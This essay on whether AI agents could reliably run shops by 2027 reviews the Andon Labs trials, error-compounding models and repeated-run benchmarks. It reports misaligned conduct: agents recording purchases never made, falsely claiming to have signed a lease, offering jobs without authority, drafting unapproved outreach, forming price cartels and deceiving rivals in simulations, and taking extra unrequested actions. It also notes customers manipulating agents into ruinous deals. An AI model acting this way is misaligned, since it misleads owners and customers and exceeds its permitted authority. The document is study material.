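# Could an AI system reliably run a shop in 2027? Demonstrations compared with sustained operation

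## What a shopkeeper does and what reliable performance would mean

Since 2025 the start-up Andon Labs, at first with the AI company Anthropic, has put AI language models in charge of small shops, starting with refrigerators and vending machines in offices and later including a boutique in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. The model chooses the stock, sets the prices and writes to suppliers, while people do the physical work. These trials are the most direct evidence on whether an AI system available in 2027 could do a shopkeeper's whole job for weeks or months without people stepping in to correct its decisions. So far, people have often had to step in.

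That is surprising given what the same family of models has done elsewhere. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found working with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of the prime numbers and had been open since 1859 (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians ran several checkers on it and confirmed the next day that the steps are valid (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). In April 2026 Andon Labs had given an agent built on another Claude model, Sonnet 4.6, a budget of $100,000 to open a San Francisco boutique, Andon Market. The shop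 was ready for its opening day, but SFist (2026) reported that the agent had failed to schedule any staff.

The comparison is a bit unfair. Sonnet 4.6 was an older model; a photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) shows that by December the tablet on the shop's counter displayed the name Claude Fable 5.2. Alpöge was also there to steer the mathematics, and Lean checks whether a step holds, whereas an empty rota can go unnoticed until nobody comes to unlock the door. Still, people had expected this mismatch. An essay from early 2025, *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?*, opens with Jack Morris's remark that AI may solve the Riemann hypothesis "before it can reliably plan me a weekend trip to Boston". A mathematician commenting under the essay objected that a human who proved such a thing would need judgement, memory and a grip on complexity,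 the abilities the essay found missing in AI. The same commenter allowed that a machine might get there by something closer to brute force, as in chess, in which case the proof would be little evidence that AI can run a shop.

### Agents, scaffolds and context windows

A language model by itself only produces text. To run a shop, it has to work as an agent, with software that runs it in a loop. The model picks an action, such as sending an email or changing a price, receives the result as new text, and picks the next action. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first office trial, in which the agent was Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius by the staff. It could search the web, email for help with physical work, chat with customers, change prices at the checkout and keep notes.

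The agent needs its notes because a model can take only a limited amount of text into account at one time, called its context window, and a month of messages and sales does not fit. The agent loses anything that drops out of the window unless it wrote it down earlier and looks it up when needed. In August 2026, Andon Market's agent, Luna, moved to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reported that Luna had lost track of the attendance policy it had written itself. Researchers use the term long-term coherence for keeping to a goal, and to earlier facts and decisions, over a long run of actions.

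A model's scaffold consists of its tools, notes, reminders and instructions, and any other agents it works with. A better scaffold can make the same model a better shopkeeper. For the second phase of the office trial, the developers added software for tracking customers, a display of what each item had cost, and an instruction to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) attributes much of the improvement to these changes and to newer models. Andon Labs predicts in its Y Combinator company profile, *Andon Labs*, that by 2027 models will be useful without software built around them, apart from safety controls.

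It seems right to judge the model and scaffold together, since a shop owner would buy them together. But the scaffold has to be finished when the trial starts. If the agent keeps giving discounts and a developer rewrites its instructions in week three, that counts as rescuing it, just as cancelling the discounts by hand would.

### Why anyone tests AI with a business

The best-known early proposal came from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind who now heads Microsoft AI. At the time, the standard popular test of machine intelligence was still the one Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which judges exchange typed messages with a hidden partner and guess whether it is a person or a computer. By 2023 chatbots had come close to passing it. Suleyman, quoted in Fortune (2023), objected that passing would not show whether a system understood anything or could plan over long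 periods.

Suleyman (2023), in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, proposed judging an AI by what it gets done. The AI would get $100,000 and have a few months to make $1 million on an online retail platform. It would have to research and design products, deal with manufacturers and shippers, negotiate contracts and run the advertising. A human would still approve various steps, open the bank account and sign the papers. Suleyman thought this could be as little as two years away, which would have meant the summer of 2025. Agarwal (2026), in *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*, reports that in January 2026 Suleyman still named it as the milestone to watch for, now with the condition that the AI make the money legally.

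Hackaday (2023) objected that by this measure most people aren't intelligent either. Suleyman partly answered this by writing that he wanted to know what a machine can do, not whether it is intelligent as such. The test has a different defect for judging a shopkeeper. No corner shop aims at a tenfold return in a few months, and one lucky product could deliver it. An agent that hit the target once in twenty attempts could pass, while one that made a modest profit every month would fail. The test is also online, so it leaves out premises, staff and shoplifting.

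Anthropic said it ran its office shop because a model's economic usefulness depends on whether it can work for days or weeks without human intervention, and because a small vending business is simple enough that failing at it would be informative.

### The parts of the job

Much of shopkeeping is desk work, but less of it than the trials can make it seem.

| Part of the job | What it involves | Is a computer enough? |
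|---|---|---|
| Choosing stock | Guessing what people nearby will buy; dropping what does not sell | Yes |
| Finding suppliers | Searching, comparing, negotiating, chasing late deliveries | Yes |
| Pricing | Covering all costs without driving customers away | Yes |
| Reordering | Knowing what is on the shelf and how long delivery takes | Mostly; someone or something must count the stock |
| Bookkeeping | Recording sales, bills, wages and taxes | Yes |
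| Serving customers | Answering questions, taking payment, making people welcome | Partly |
| Complaints and theft | Deciding on refunds; noticing and deterring thieves | Complaints mostly, theft hardly |
| Managing staff | Hiring, rotas, pay, discipline | Mostly, with a human or company as legal employer |
| Obeying the law | Permits, contracts, wage rules, product rules | For knowing the rules, yes; for some signatures, no |
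| Physical work | Unpacking, shelving, cleaning, repairs | No |

Luna, the agent at Andon Market, generated the post *On Running a Real Business* thirteen days after the opening. The post describes a similar division from the agent's perspective. Luna had access to the bank account, procurement, inventory and sales data, email, telephone, the website, hiring and scheduling. It had no body and could not open accounts on some websites, and some of its tools did not work properly.

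The desk work also depends on the physical work. An agent can reorder sensibly only if its stock figures are right, and that requires someone physically checking the stock. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an *IEEE Spectrum* interview in which a clerk at Andon Market said he sometimes ignored Luna's requests to check something in the back, because he did not want to leave the sales floor unattended. His judgement was probably sound, but the agent could not see the stockroom and had to manage it without those checks.

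Following the law is also difficult because a model may know a rule but fail to consider whether it applies. In the second phase of Project Vend, the agents were ready to agree a price in advance for a large January delivery of onions until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported a theft, Claudius tried to recruit them as a security officer at $10 an hour. That is below California's minimum wage, and Claudius had no authority to hire anyone. Some acts also require a legal person, however well the agent knows the law. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* notes that Luna claimed to have signed the shop's lease, which legally required a human. Andon Labs, not the agent, employs the shop's workers.

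### Three different questions

An agent can often do a shop's desk work one task at a time. Before a *Fortune* conference in June 2026, Andon Labs let about 25 of the magazine's editors and reporters send requests to an agent named Vendo, which was to buy supplies for attendees. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the episode but does not name the underlying model. Vendo refused to buy firearms and marijuana and was not fooled by a forged letter on hotel letterhead. But when dozens of requests arrived at once, it lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it had not made, and then ordered everything the night before. The goods came just in time. Running a shop is closer to handling many tasks at once than to handling one, and Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said that the agent is very good with "a singular task" but gets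 overwhelmed by a hundred in parallel.

Whether an AI can keep a shop open depends on money as much as on skill. Andon Market has a three-year lease and a parent company whose founders never expected it to be lucrative, so it can stay open for a long time while losing money. Capable staff can also hide a manager's weaknesses. The clerk who ignored the stockroom requests also said, "It's almost like I'm running the store", with the AI holding a checklist.

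Whether an agent can match a competent human owner is harder to establish, because it requires a comparison with a person running the same premises on the same budget over the same months. Petersson says he doesn't think humans can do much better at office vending, but he builds the agents. Anthropic sets a lower bar, arguing that an AI need only compete with human performance at a lower cost in some cases. That is a fair account of when businesses would adopt such a system, but it is a weaker claim than that the system is as good as the owner.

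### A standard for "reliably"

A useful standard must be one that a shop could fail. Three months without a restart is a sensible minimum. Anthropic's first trial lasted about a month, which is too short for slow stock to pile up or for a staffing problem to develop. The dismissal at Andon Market, for example, came about four months after the opening. Reliability also means succeeding repeatedly at the same kind of task, so most of a group of similar shops, say nine in ten, should get through the three months, rather than just one.

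During that time, someone has to count the rescues, meaning the occasions when a human corrects or undoes the agent's decision. Stacking shelves on the agent's orders does not count, and neither does advice that any owner might get from an accountant. Anthropic makes much the same distinction between helping its agents with physical tasks and getting them out of trouble with customers. A shop clearly passes if it needs no rescues in three months and clearly fails if it needs one a week.

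Approvals make rescues hard to count. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes an agent at one of the company's vending machines that drafted an email to MIT in 2025 about licensing its algorithms. A human reviewer stopped the email. This belongs in a count of rescues, though it could easily be left out because no damage followed. Accounts of Andon Market conflict. Luna's post lists orders and schedule changes that no human approved first, but the newspaper SFGate, as quoted by Slashdot, reported in September 2026 that people still had to rubber-stamp Luna's decisions. Readers had asked for logs that would separate human decisions from AI ones, and Luna gave examples in the post.

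Profit has to mean what remains after rent, wages and the cost of running the model. Andon Market's rent is $7,500 a month, or about $250 a day, according to The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* If half of every sale is margin, the shop must sell about $500 of goods a day to cover rent, before it pays two full-time workers. SFGate found that the shop's revenue was far below its bill for the AI.

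A shop can also make a profit illegally or dishonestly. Blockworks reported that in Andon Labs' simulated markets, the model Claude Opus 4.6 formed price cartels and deceived competitors about suppliers. A reliable shopkeeper earns money lawfully, tells customers the truth and keeps accurate books. A note that records an item as bought when it wasn't fails the bookkeeping requirement, even if nobody meant to deceive.

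Some customers also try to talk the agent into a bad deal. One persuaded an office agent running Claude Sonnet 4 to offer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. On most days people tried to fool each of Andon Labs' office machines several times, far more often than happens in a normal shop, and the company concedes that this makes the trials somewhat less realistic. A fair trial would use ordinary customers and a few determined cheats, and would require that no cheat can cost the shop more than it takes in on a bad day.

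### The dispute in brief

Sceptics claim that skill at mathematics or code is not enough to run things. In *Do we already have AGI?* (2026), Todd argued that nearly anyone could still beat AI at dealing with scammers and at running a project longer than about two days. On this view, better scaffolding may not close the gaps, because some of them seem to be in the models' raw skills.

Optimists reply that most of the failures in the shops had identifiable causes, which better tools, better instructions and stronger models are already removing. Petersson estimates that AI is "zero years" from running a vending business and perhaps two years from running something like Walmart.

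## The theoretical argument: why success on single tasks may not add up

An agent that rarely makes mistakes can still be likely to make one in a month, because running a shop takes so many decisions. If it makes each decision correctly with probability p, and the decisions succeed or fail independently, it gets n in a row right with probability p^n. A small shop might need 40 decisions a day, such as replies to customers, reorders and changes to the rota, which makes 1,200 over 30 days. If the agent is right 99.9% of the time, its chance of getting through the month without an error is 0.999^1200, or about 30%.

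Repairing errors helps as much as avoiding them. If the agent notices and fixes nine errors in ten before they do any harm, only one decision in 10,000 leaves an uncorrected error, and the chance of a month with no uncorrected errors rises to about 89%. If the owner has to catch the errors instead, an agent that gets 99.9% of decisions right makes about 1.2 errors a month and so needs rescuing about once a month, which is far better than once a week but falls short of three months with no rescues.

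At 40 decisions a day, the formula gives these results:

| Decisions that turn out right | Average errors in 30 days | Chance of a month without errors | Days until the chance of no errors falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 12 | About 1 in 170,000 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 1.2 | 30% | 17 |
| 99.99% | 0.12 | 89% | 173 |

People usually take this arithmetic as bad news for AI. The AI researcher Yann LeCun relied on similar assumptions in a 2023 debate, where one of his slides was headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) draws a more hopeful conclusion from it. The paper calculates the number of steps H a model can take before its chance of a flawless run drops to s, which is H = ln(s) / ln(p). Raising the accuracy of each step, p, from 99.9% to 99.99% would hardly show up on a test of single decisions, but it lengthens the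 run tenfold, from 17 days to nearly six months. Progress that looks slow on short tests could therefore still mean fast growth in the length of work a model can finish.

### How a shop departs from the formula

The formula treats every error as fatal, a standard no human shopkeeper would meet. Ordering too much yoghurt costs a few dollars, while honouring the office agent's $50,000 store-credit offer could put a small shop out of business. Suppose one error in a hundred is ruinous. At 1.2 errors a month, the shop then runs a 1.2% risk of ruin each month and about 13% over a year. An owner might tolerate many small losses but would probably not accept that risk.

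Average accuracy therefore leaves out much of what an owner needs to know. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) calls serious violations a "tail phenomenon" and keeps them out of its overall reliability score, because otherwise an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% could score well. Its measures also leave out deliberate attacks, so a shop with a few determined cheats among its customers would face risks they don't cover.

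Errors also tend to share causes. If the agent's notes contain a wrong wholesale price, it will misprice everything from that supplier. Suppose the agent makes no errors in nine months out of ten, but in the tenth a mistake like this causes it to get 1% of its decisions wrong. Its average accuracy is still 99.9%, but 90% of its months are now free of errors instead of 30%, and the bad month has about a dozen errors.

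There is some evidence that agents fail in clusters like this. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, runs each of its test tasks several times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites a count by Nguyen and Fithian in which the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

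This makes the assumption about repairs look optimistic. A second copy of the same model checking the first will probably miss many of the same errors. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), however, argues that errors on the important individual words in a model's output vary between attempts, so a majority vote over several attempts removes many of them. Both could be true, since a model may make random errors on steps it can do, which voting reduces, and fail every time on steps it can't.

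*Beyond Exponential Decay* also argues that only 5 to 10% of the words a model produces depend on text from much earlier, so its reliability is determined by a few decision points. Something similar seems likely in a shop, where most of the 40 daily decisions are routine. If two a day matter, that makes 60 a month, and an agent that gets each one right 99.9% of the time has a 94% chance of getting all 60 right. But the decisions that matter may also be the hard ones, and at 99% accuracy the chance drops to 55%. *LEAD* (2026), a study of long puzzles that models had to solve without tools, found that errors were concentrated on a few hard steps and that the models could not recover from these errors.

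I would be wrong to treat recovery as a fixed percentage, since it depends on the decision.

The agent can correct a bad price, and a supplier will often cancel an order that has not shipped, but a dismissal or a signed contract is much harder to reverse. The agent also has to notice the error. When *Fortune*'s test agent recorded purchases it had not made, its records looked fine, and only someone looking for the goods could have discovered that they were missing.

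Engineers can build some recovery into the scaffold. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) reports a model working through a chain of 196 dependent steps in MD5, a calculation in which one wrong digit ruins the result. The system made its arithmetic reliable by repeating the basic operations and comparing the answers. That works when each operation has one right answer, but asking a model repeatedly how many scarves to order for October does not produce a right answer to compare with.

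### Ord's half-life model

The shop example uses made-up error rates, but the philosopher Toby Ord tried to explain measured ones in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He started from METR's time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

Ord hypothesized that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with minutes measured by how long a skilled person would take to do the work. Statisticians call this chance the hazard rate. If it is constant, the chance of success falls exponentially with task length, as in radioactive decay. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing a task of length h has a 25% chance at twice that length and 12.5% at three times. In general, its chance at length t is 0.5^(t/h), so h is the agent's half-life.

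An agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two days' work in a row. If it has a 50% chance of getting through each day's work, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both days.

The model also predicts that an agent with half-life h will succeed with probability q on tasks of length h × ln(q) / ln(0.5). That length is about 0.32 of the half-life for 80% success and about 0.014 for 99%. An agent with a half-life of 24 hours would be 80% reliable on tasks of just under eight hours, but 99% reliable only on tasks of about 21 minutes. Assuming that horizons double every seven months, Ord estimated that the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does.

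The constant hazard rate fitted METR's results roughly as well as the curve METR had used, with one adjustable number instead of two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The ratio between them is 0.25, while a constant hazard rate predicts 0.32. Ord attributed the difference to noise. But METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons across models, so the predicted ratio seems too high in general.

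The humans in METR's data did not fit either. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which would imply 6% at 12 hours, but they were still above 20%. Perhaps people are better at recovering from their mistakes. Ord pointed out that the gap could also come from averaging over people of different ability.

By February 2026, Ord had changed his mind. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* uses a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which has an extra parameter, k, for whether the hazard rate rises or falls during a task. The rate is constant if k is 1 and falls if k is below 1. The best-fitting k was below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans.

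If the hazard falls during a task, an agent is more likely to finish tasks longer than its 50% horizon, and less likely to finish shorter ones, than if the hazard were constant. With k at 0.6, an agent with a 24-hour horizon would finish a task ten times as long about 6% of the time, instead of 0.1%, but its 99% horizon would shrink from 21 minutes to about 75 seconds. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon 20 times longer. Ord concluded that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". METR does not publish any, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

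Even the falling hazard may only reflect a mix of easy and hard tasks. Suppose an agent has a constant half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the other half. It will then succeed at 36% of eight-hour tasks and 25% of 16-hour tasks. With a single half-life, doubling the length would square the success rate, giving 13%. The hazard appears to fall as tasks go on, although it is constant within each task, because nearly all the successes at these lengths come from the easier half.

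Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao proved that no curve of either type, however well measured, can rule out a hazard that rises during a task. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative, and in METR's repeated runs Zhao found no sign of a falling hazard and, for some leading models, signs of a rising one. This interpretation assumes that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps on their own, but in Zhao's experiments with two smaller models they were harder.

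Whether a month of shopkeeping counts as one long task may matter more than the shape of the curve. METR would not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. Much of a shop's work can be divided in the same way, since a reply to one customer rarely depends on the reply to another. But reordering depends on what the agent ordered last week, and disciplining staff depends on the rules it gave them. The half-life model should apply mainly to this connected work, and even there it is too pessimistic when the agent can correct a mistake later.

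### What a successful demonstration proves

A demonstration shows that a system can do a task, but a shop owner needs to know how often it will succeed. If a system succeeds 20% of the time and its developer tries ten times, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. The developer can then publish the successful run without lying, and viewers cannot tell it from one by a system that succeeds every time.

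Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving cars from 2017 to 2022, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that he had a perfect Waymo ride around Palo Alto in about 2014. He thought then that the technology was very close, but more than a decade later he still considered it unfinished. He calls the work in between a "march of nines", in which 90% reliability is the first nine, 99% is the second, and each further nine takes as much work as the one before.

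Karpathy meant this as a warning about demos, but combined with the formula above, it is fairly encouraging. If each additional nine of reliability takes the same effort, each round of effort makes the run without errors ten times longer. He also limits the warning to work where failure has serious consequences. By that measure, running a snack shop should be easier than driving a car, provided someone has capped what the agent can spend or promise.

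Karpathy's other point about driverless cars was that remote staff help them more than passengers might expect, though he admitted he knew no specifics about Waymo. A shop with nobody visibly in charge could likewise depend on a developer who corrects the agent remotely. Karpathy has since become more positive about agents. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, a summary of a later interview, reports that agentic workflows now work, and that he still directs them and feels like the bottleneck.

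The objection that successes are selected does not apply to all the evidence. One success is enough for a mathematical proof, which would be just as valid if Claude had failed at the Riemann hypothesis a thousand times first. METR runs each task six times independently and scores every run, so one lucky run can't determine the result. Anthropic published its office agent's mistakes along with its successes. For shops, selection may even favor failures, since an agent that forgets to schedule any staff is more likely to make the news than one that has an ordinary day.

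Even if every run is reported, the choice of tasks can still skew the results. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria that a computer can score, and METR says that agents do worse on messier ones. The number of runs also matters. If the true pass rate were 90%, 29 shops would all get through their three months about 5% of the time, so it would take roughly 29 straight successes to be fairly confident that the true rate was above 90%. A single boutique's success would be compatible with a much lower rate.

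### Learning on the job

The compounding formula holds p, the chance of success at each step, constant, but a person's p usually rises with experience. After six months, a shopkeeper knows which regular customers want to be left alone and which supplier delivers on Thursday when he has written Tuesday.

In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, its host, Dwarkesh Patel, argued that language models can't improve with practice, as a person would, and that this is why companies find it so hard to get ordinary work out of them. He had spent more than a hundred hours building tools to tidy transcripts and pick out clips, and rated the models five out of ten. A new human editor might start no better, but would notice what audiences liked and adjust. A model starts each session with the same abilities, and the user can only rewrite its instructions.

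Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and handing the next one a page of notes. No notes, however good, would let a beginner play Charlie Parker. He grants that models learn within a session. When he rewrote a few paragraphs of an essay, the model's later suggestions improved, but the improvement vanished when the session ended. Summarising the session for the next one only partly helps. The programming tool Claude Code would sometimes undo an optimisation he had worked out with it, because the summary left out the reason for it.

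Luna's lost attendance policy is a simpler failure than these, because the policy was already written down and the agent only had to look it up. Better search through its notes might fix that. Patel's argument is about knowledge that nobody has written down, and a shop has plenty of it.

The replies under the essay mostly accepted that learning matters but disputed how far off it is. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued that people learn at work largely by noticing what went well and adjusting, which is close to reinforcement learning, a method developers already use to train models. On this view, the gap between AI and people is one of degree, as models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example. Greenblatt also thought that other problems, such as getting confused, hold agents back on most useful tasks.

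Both weaknesses would make it harder to run a shop. Sales figures provide feedback, but they arrive slowly and mix the effect of a new price with those of the weather and school holidays. An agent that learns little from each example would need many months of sales data. A chain might avoid this wait because, as Patel notes, copies of a model that could learn on the job could pool what they learned.

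Much of the later work leaves the model unchanged and improves its notes. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), an agent writes down skills in plain language, revises them after feedback and retrieves them for later tasks. Deciding where a lesson applies is difficult. A rule learned from one kind of programming problem can end up in the instructions for another. A shop agent that learned to refuse all refunds after dealing with cheats might refuse one to a customer with a broken lamp.

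*Continual Learning Bench* (2026) compares the main substitutes for learning in models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.4: keeping the whole history in the context window, letting the model maintain a notepad, and using software to extract memories and retrieve the ten most relevant. Keeping the whole history avoids the problem Patel raises about summaries, but only until the window is full.

The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a direct test of these methods, suggests that they still need improvement. It has 120 professional tasks, each with five levels. An agent must pass one level to reach the next, and later levels build on experience from earlier ones. The best system cleared 47.7% of the levels and finished all five in 23.3% of the tasks. By the compounding formula, a constant pass rate of about 75% per level would produce nearly the same figures. The agents may still have learned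 from earlier levels, because harder later levels could offset any improvement.

An AI may not need this kind of learning to run a shop. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz replied that once he has worked out how to make AI do something, he doesn't have to work it out again. Developers could likewise teach an agent bookkeeping and stock control once and sell it to every shop. Patel sees such preparation as a bad sign in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He observes that AI companies pay for special training environments to teach models to use a web browser or Excel, which would be pointless if the models were soon going to learn such things on the job.

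On Patel's timeline, a competent shop agent could arrive before an AI that learns as people do. In June 2025 he gave even odds that AI could do a small business's taxes end to end by 2028, including chasing missing receipts, and that it could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032. One *AI 2027* writer replied that the second could come by the end of 2028, because AI would by then be speeding up AI research. In December Patel told Dwarkesh Podcast readers to expect early versions of continual learning in 2026, with human-level learning perhaps another five to ten years away. The early versions would probably be enough for a shop selling the same few dozen products to the same office, but not for a boutique that has to keep up with local tastes.

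## Controlled experiments on repeatability and long runs

Ord's models estimate reliability from success rates on tasks of different lengths. Researchers can also measure it directly, by giving an agent the same task many times or by having it repeat one trivial step until it makes a mistake. Nobody corrects the agent during these tests, so the scores reflect only the model and its scaffold.

### Simulated shop customers

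Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, tested agents as customer service staff for an imaginary online shop with 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent can look up and change orders but must follow a written policy. For example, it may exchange items from a delivered order only once, so it must find out every item the customer wants to exchange before acting. A second language model plays the customer from a script that the agent can't see. In one of the 115 retail tasks, the script describes a customer named Mei Davis, who is in debt, sad and says very little. She wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can only do the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money.

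Each script allows only one correct outcome, so a program can grade the attempt by comparing the shop's database with the correct one and checking that the agent gave the customer the figures she needed. The grading is fast and objective but a bit lenient, because an agent that processed the return without asking Davis to confirm it would break the policy and could still pass.

Programming tests often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. This measure makes sense when software can pick out the attempt that worked. An agent serving a shop customer gets only one attempt, so Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. If an agent tries a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. With seven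 successes in eight attempts, pass^4 is 35/70, or 50%, and pass^8 is zero.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of its attempts. If it has the same 90% chance on every task and the attempts are independent, its pass^8 is 0.9^8, or 43%. If it always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth, its pass^8 is 90%. Other mixes of easy and hard tasks fall in between.

In a shop, an agent that fails at random would let down one customer in ten, and trying again would usually help. If it always failed on certain kinds of request instead, it would let down every customer who made one, even after retrying, but the owner could learn which requests those were and handle them personally.

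In 2024 the best model, GPT-4o, succeeded in 61% of its attempts at retail tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at the same task, was under 25%. The model was far too unreliable for a real shop. But if every task had been equally hard, its pass^8 would have been only 2%, so it was already fairly consistent about which customers it could help.

Yao and colleagues examined 36 of the model's failures. In just over half, it had entered a wrong detail or given the customer wrong information. In a quarter it had misapplied the rules, and in most of the rest it had dealt with only part of the request. Removing the written policy lowered its retail score only from 61% to 57%, which suggests it had mostly been using common sense. On airline tasks with stranger rules, removing the policy lowered the score from 33% to 11%. A shop with unusual rules on returns would have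 had trouble with this model.

Scores have risen a lot since then, partly because researchers have corrected faulty tasks. *SEATauBench* (2026) notes that the retail and airline tasks now have revised versions and that the latest edition, τ³-bench, adds banking and spoken conversation. On the retail tasks in the previous edition, τ²-bench, *XYEval* (2026) reports 89.5% for GPT-5.5 and 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, so a shop in 2026 could have had an agent close to the 90% one in the example. By the same arithmetic, GPT-5.5's score implies a pass^8 of at least 41%.

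*XYEval* also tested requests that came with a misleading suggestion. GPT-5.5 dropped to 78.1%, Claude Opus 4.8 to 79.0% and Gemini 3.7 Flash from 87.7% to 66.7%. These drops seem more worrying for a shop than the ordinary failures, since well-meaning customers often propose the wrong fix for their own problem.

### Which failures repeat

Newer tests repeat each task more often and cover more of a business. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 507 business tasks, 98 of them in retail, 20 times each. In a typical retail task, a customer wants a refund for part of an order. The agent has to find the right item, check that it qualifies, ask for any missing confirmation and leave all other records unchanged. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) covers auditing, which is closer to a shop's bookkeeping, and repeats each task eight times.

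| Tasks and model | One attempt succeeds | All attempts succeed | All succeed, if every task were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop customers, GPT-4o (Yao and colleagues) | 61% | Under 25% (8 attempts) | 2% |
| Audits, Claude Opus 5.5 (*FinancialAuditBench*) | 69% | 44% (8 attempts) | 5% |
| Audits, Claude Fable 5.1 (*FinancialAuditBench*) | 66% | 31% (8 attempts) | 4% |
| Audits, GPT-6 Astra (*FinancialAuditBench*) | 44% | 13% (8 attempts) | 0.1% |
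| Business tasks, Claude Opus 5 (Li and colleagues) | 66.5% | 47.5% (20 attempts) | 0.03% |
| Business tasks, Kimi-K3 (Li and colleagues) | 57.4% | 17.6% (20 attempts) | Under 0.01% |

Every model in the table fails mostly on particular tasks. Claude Opus 5 completed 241 of the 507 business tasks in all 20 attempts and succeeded in about 36% of its attempts at the others. Some models are much more erratic. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, solved 89% of the same tasks at least once but only 11% every time.

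The most encouraging figures come from *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), whose 467 tasks are long chains of requests to other software, each depending on earlier ones. When models had to succeed in all five attempts at a task rather than in a single attempt, the leading models' scores fell by only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points, while the score of the small model GPT-5.4 mini fell by 26.3 points. Counting only the best of several attempts would hide most of this difference, but an agent that has already sent an order to a supplier can't take it back by trying again.

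*E-Bench* (2026) found a wider gap for leading models than *APIFlow-Bench* did. GPT-5.5 completed 83% of the *E-Bench* tasks at least once in three tries and 58% all three times. The gap is wider partly because *E-Bench* compares success in at least one attempt with success in every attempt, while *APIFlow-Bench* starts from the success rate on a single attempt. The tasks may differ too, so a leading model could be almost perfectly repeatable in one business and erratic in another.

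Better models don't necessarily fix the failures that repeat. *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, from Toloka, which sells data and testing to AI developers, looks at tasks that a GPT or Claude model sometimes passes and sometimes fails. In about 74% of these cases, all the failing runs get the same field wrong in the same way. Upgrading the model fixes many of the intermittent failures, but the new model still fails 93 to 99% of the tasks that the old one always failed. This pattern can't hold across many generations, because τ-bench's retail scores climbed from 61% to nearly 90% in two years. But it suggests that an owner shouldn't expect the next release to solve a particular problem.

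Upgrading a model can make its performance worse. Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* compares GPT-5.5 with two versions of GPT-5.6 on 711 business workflows, each run five times. The newer models scored 3.7 to 8.7 points lower. They often found the right information and made the right change, but then did something extra, such as opening a duplicate case. A shop that switched models overnight might not have noticed this kind of error until it received a duplicate delivery. Toloka collected the results for the old and new models months apart and can't rule out a hidden change in how OpenAI served them. The drop also looks like an exception, since all eleven other upgrades Toloka tested within a model family improved the score.

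The model with the best results is also not always the most consistent. On difficult programming tasks, *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 36, but Astra earned full marks in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with nine for Opus. In the audits, however, Astra was much less consistent than Opus. Single-attempt scores are still a decent guide to choosing a model. On the game-programming tasks of *OpenGameEval* (2026), ranking models by one attempt gave nearly the same order as ranking them by success in all five attempts (correlation 0.90).

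### Following a plan for a long time

Shopkeepers make many of their mistakes on easy tasks that they repeat many times. It is easy to slip when logging the hundredth delivery, for example. Sinha and colleagues built an experiment in 2025 that contains only such tasks.

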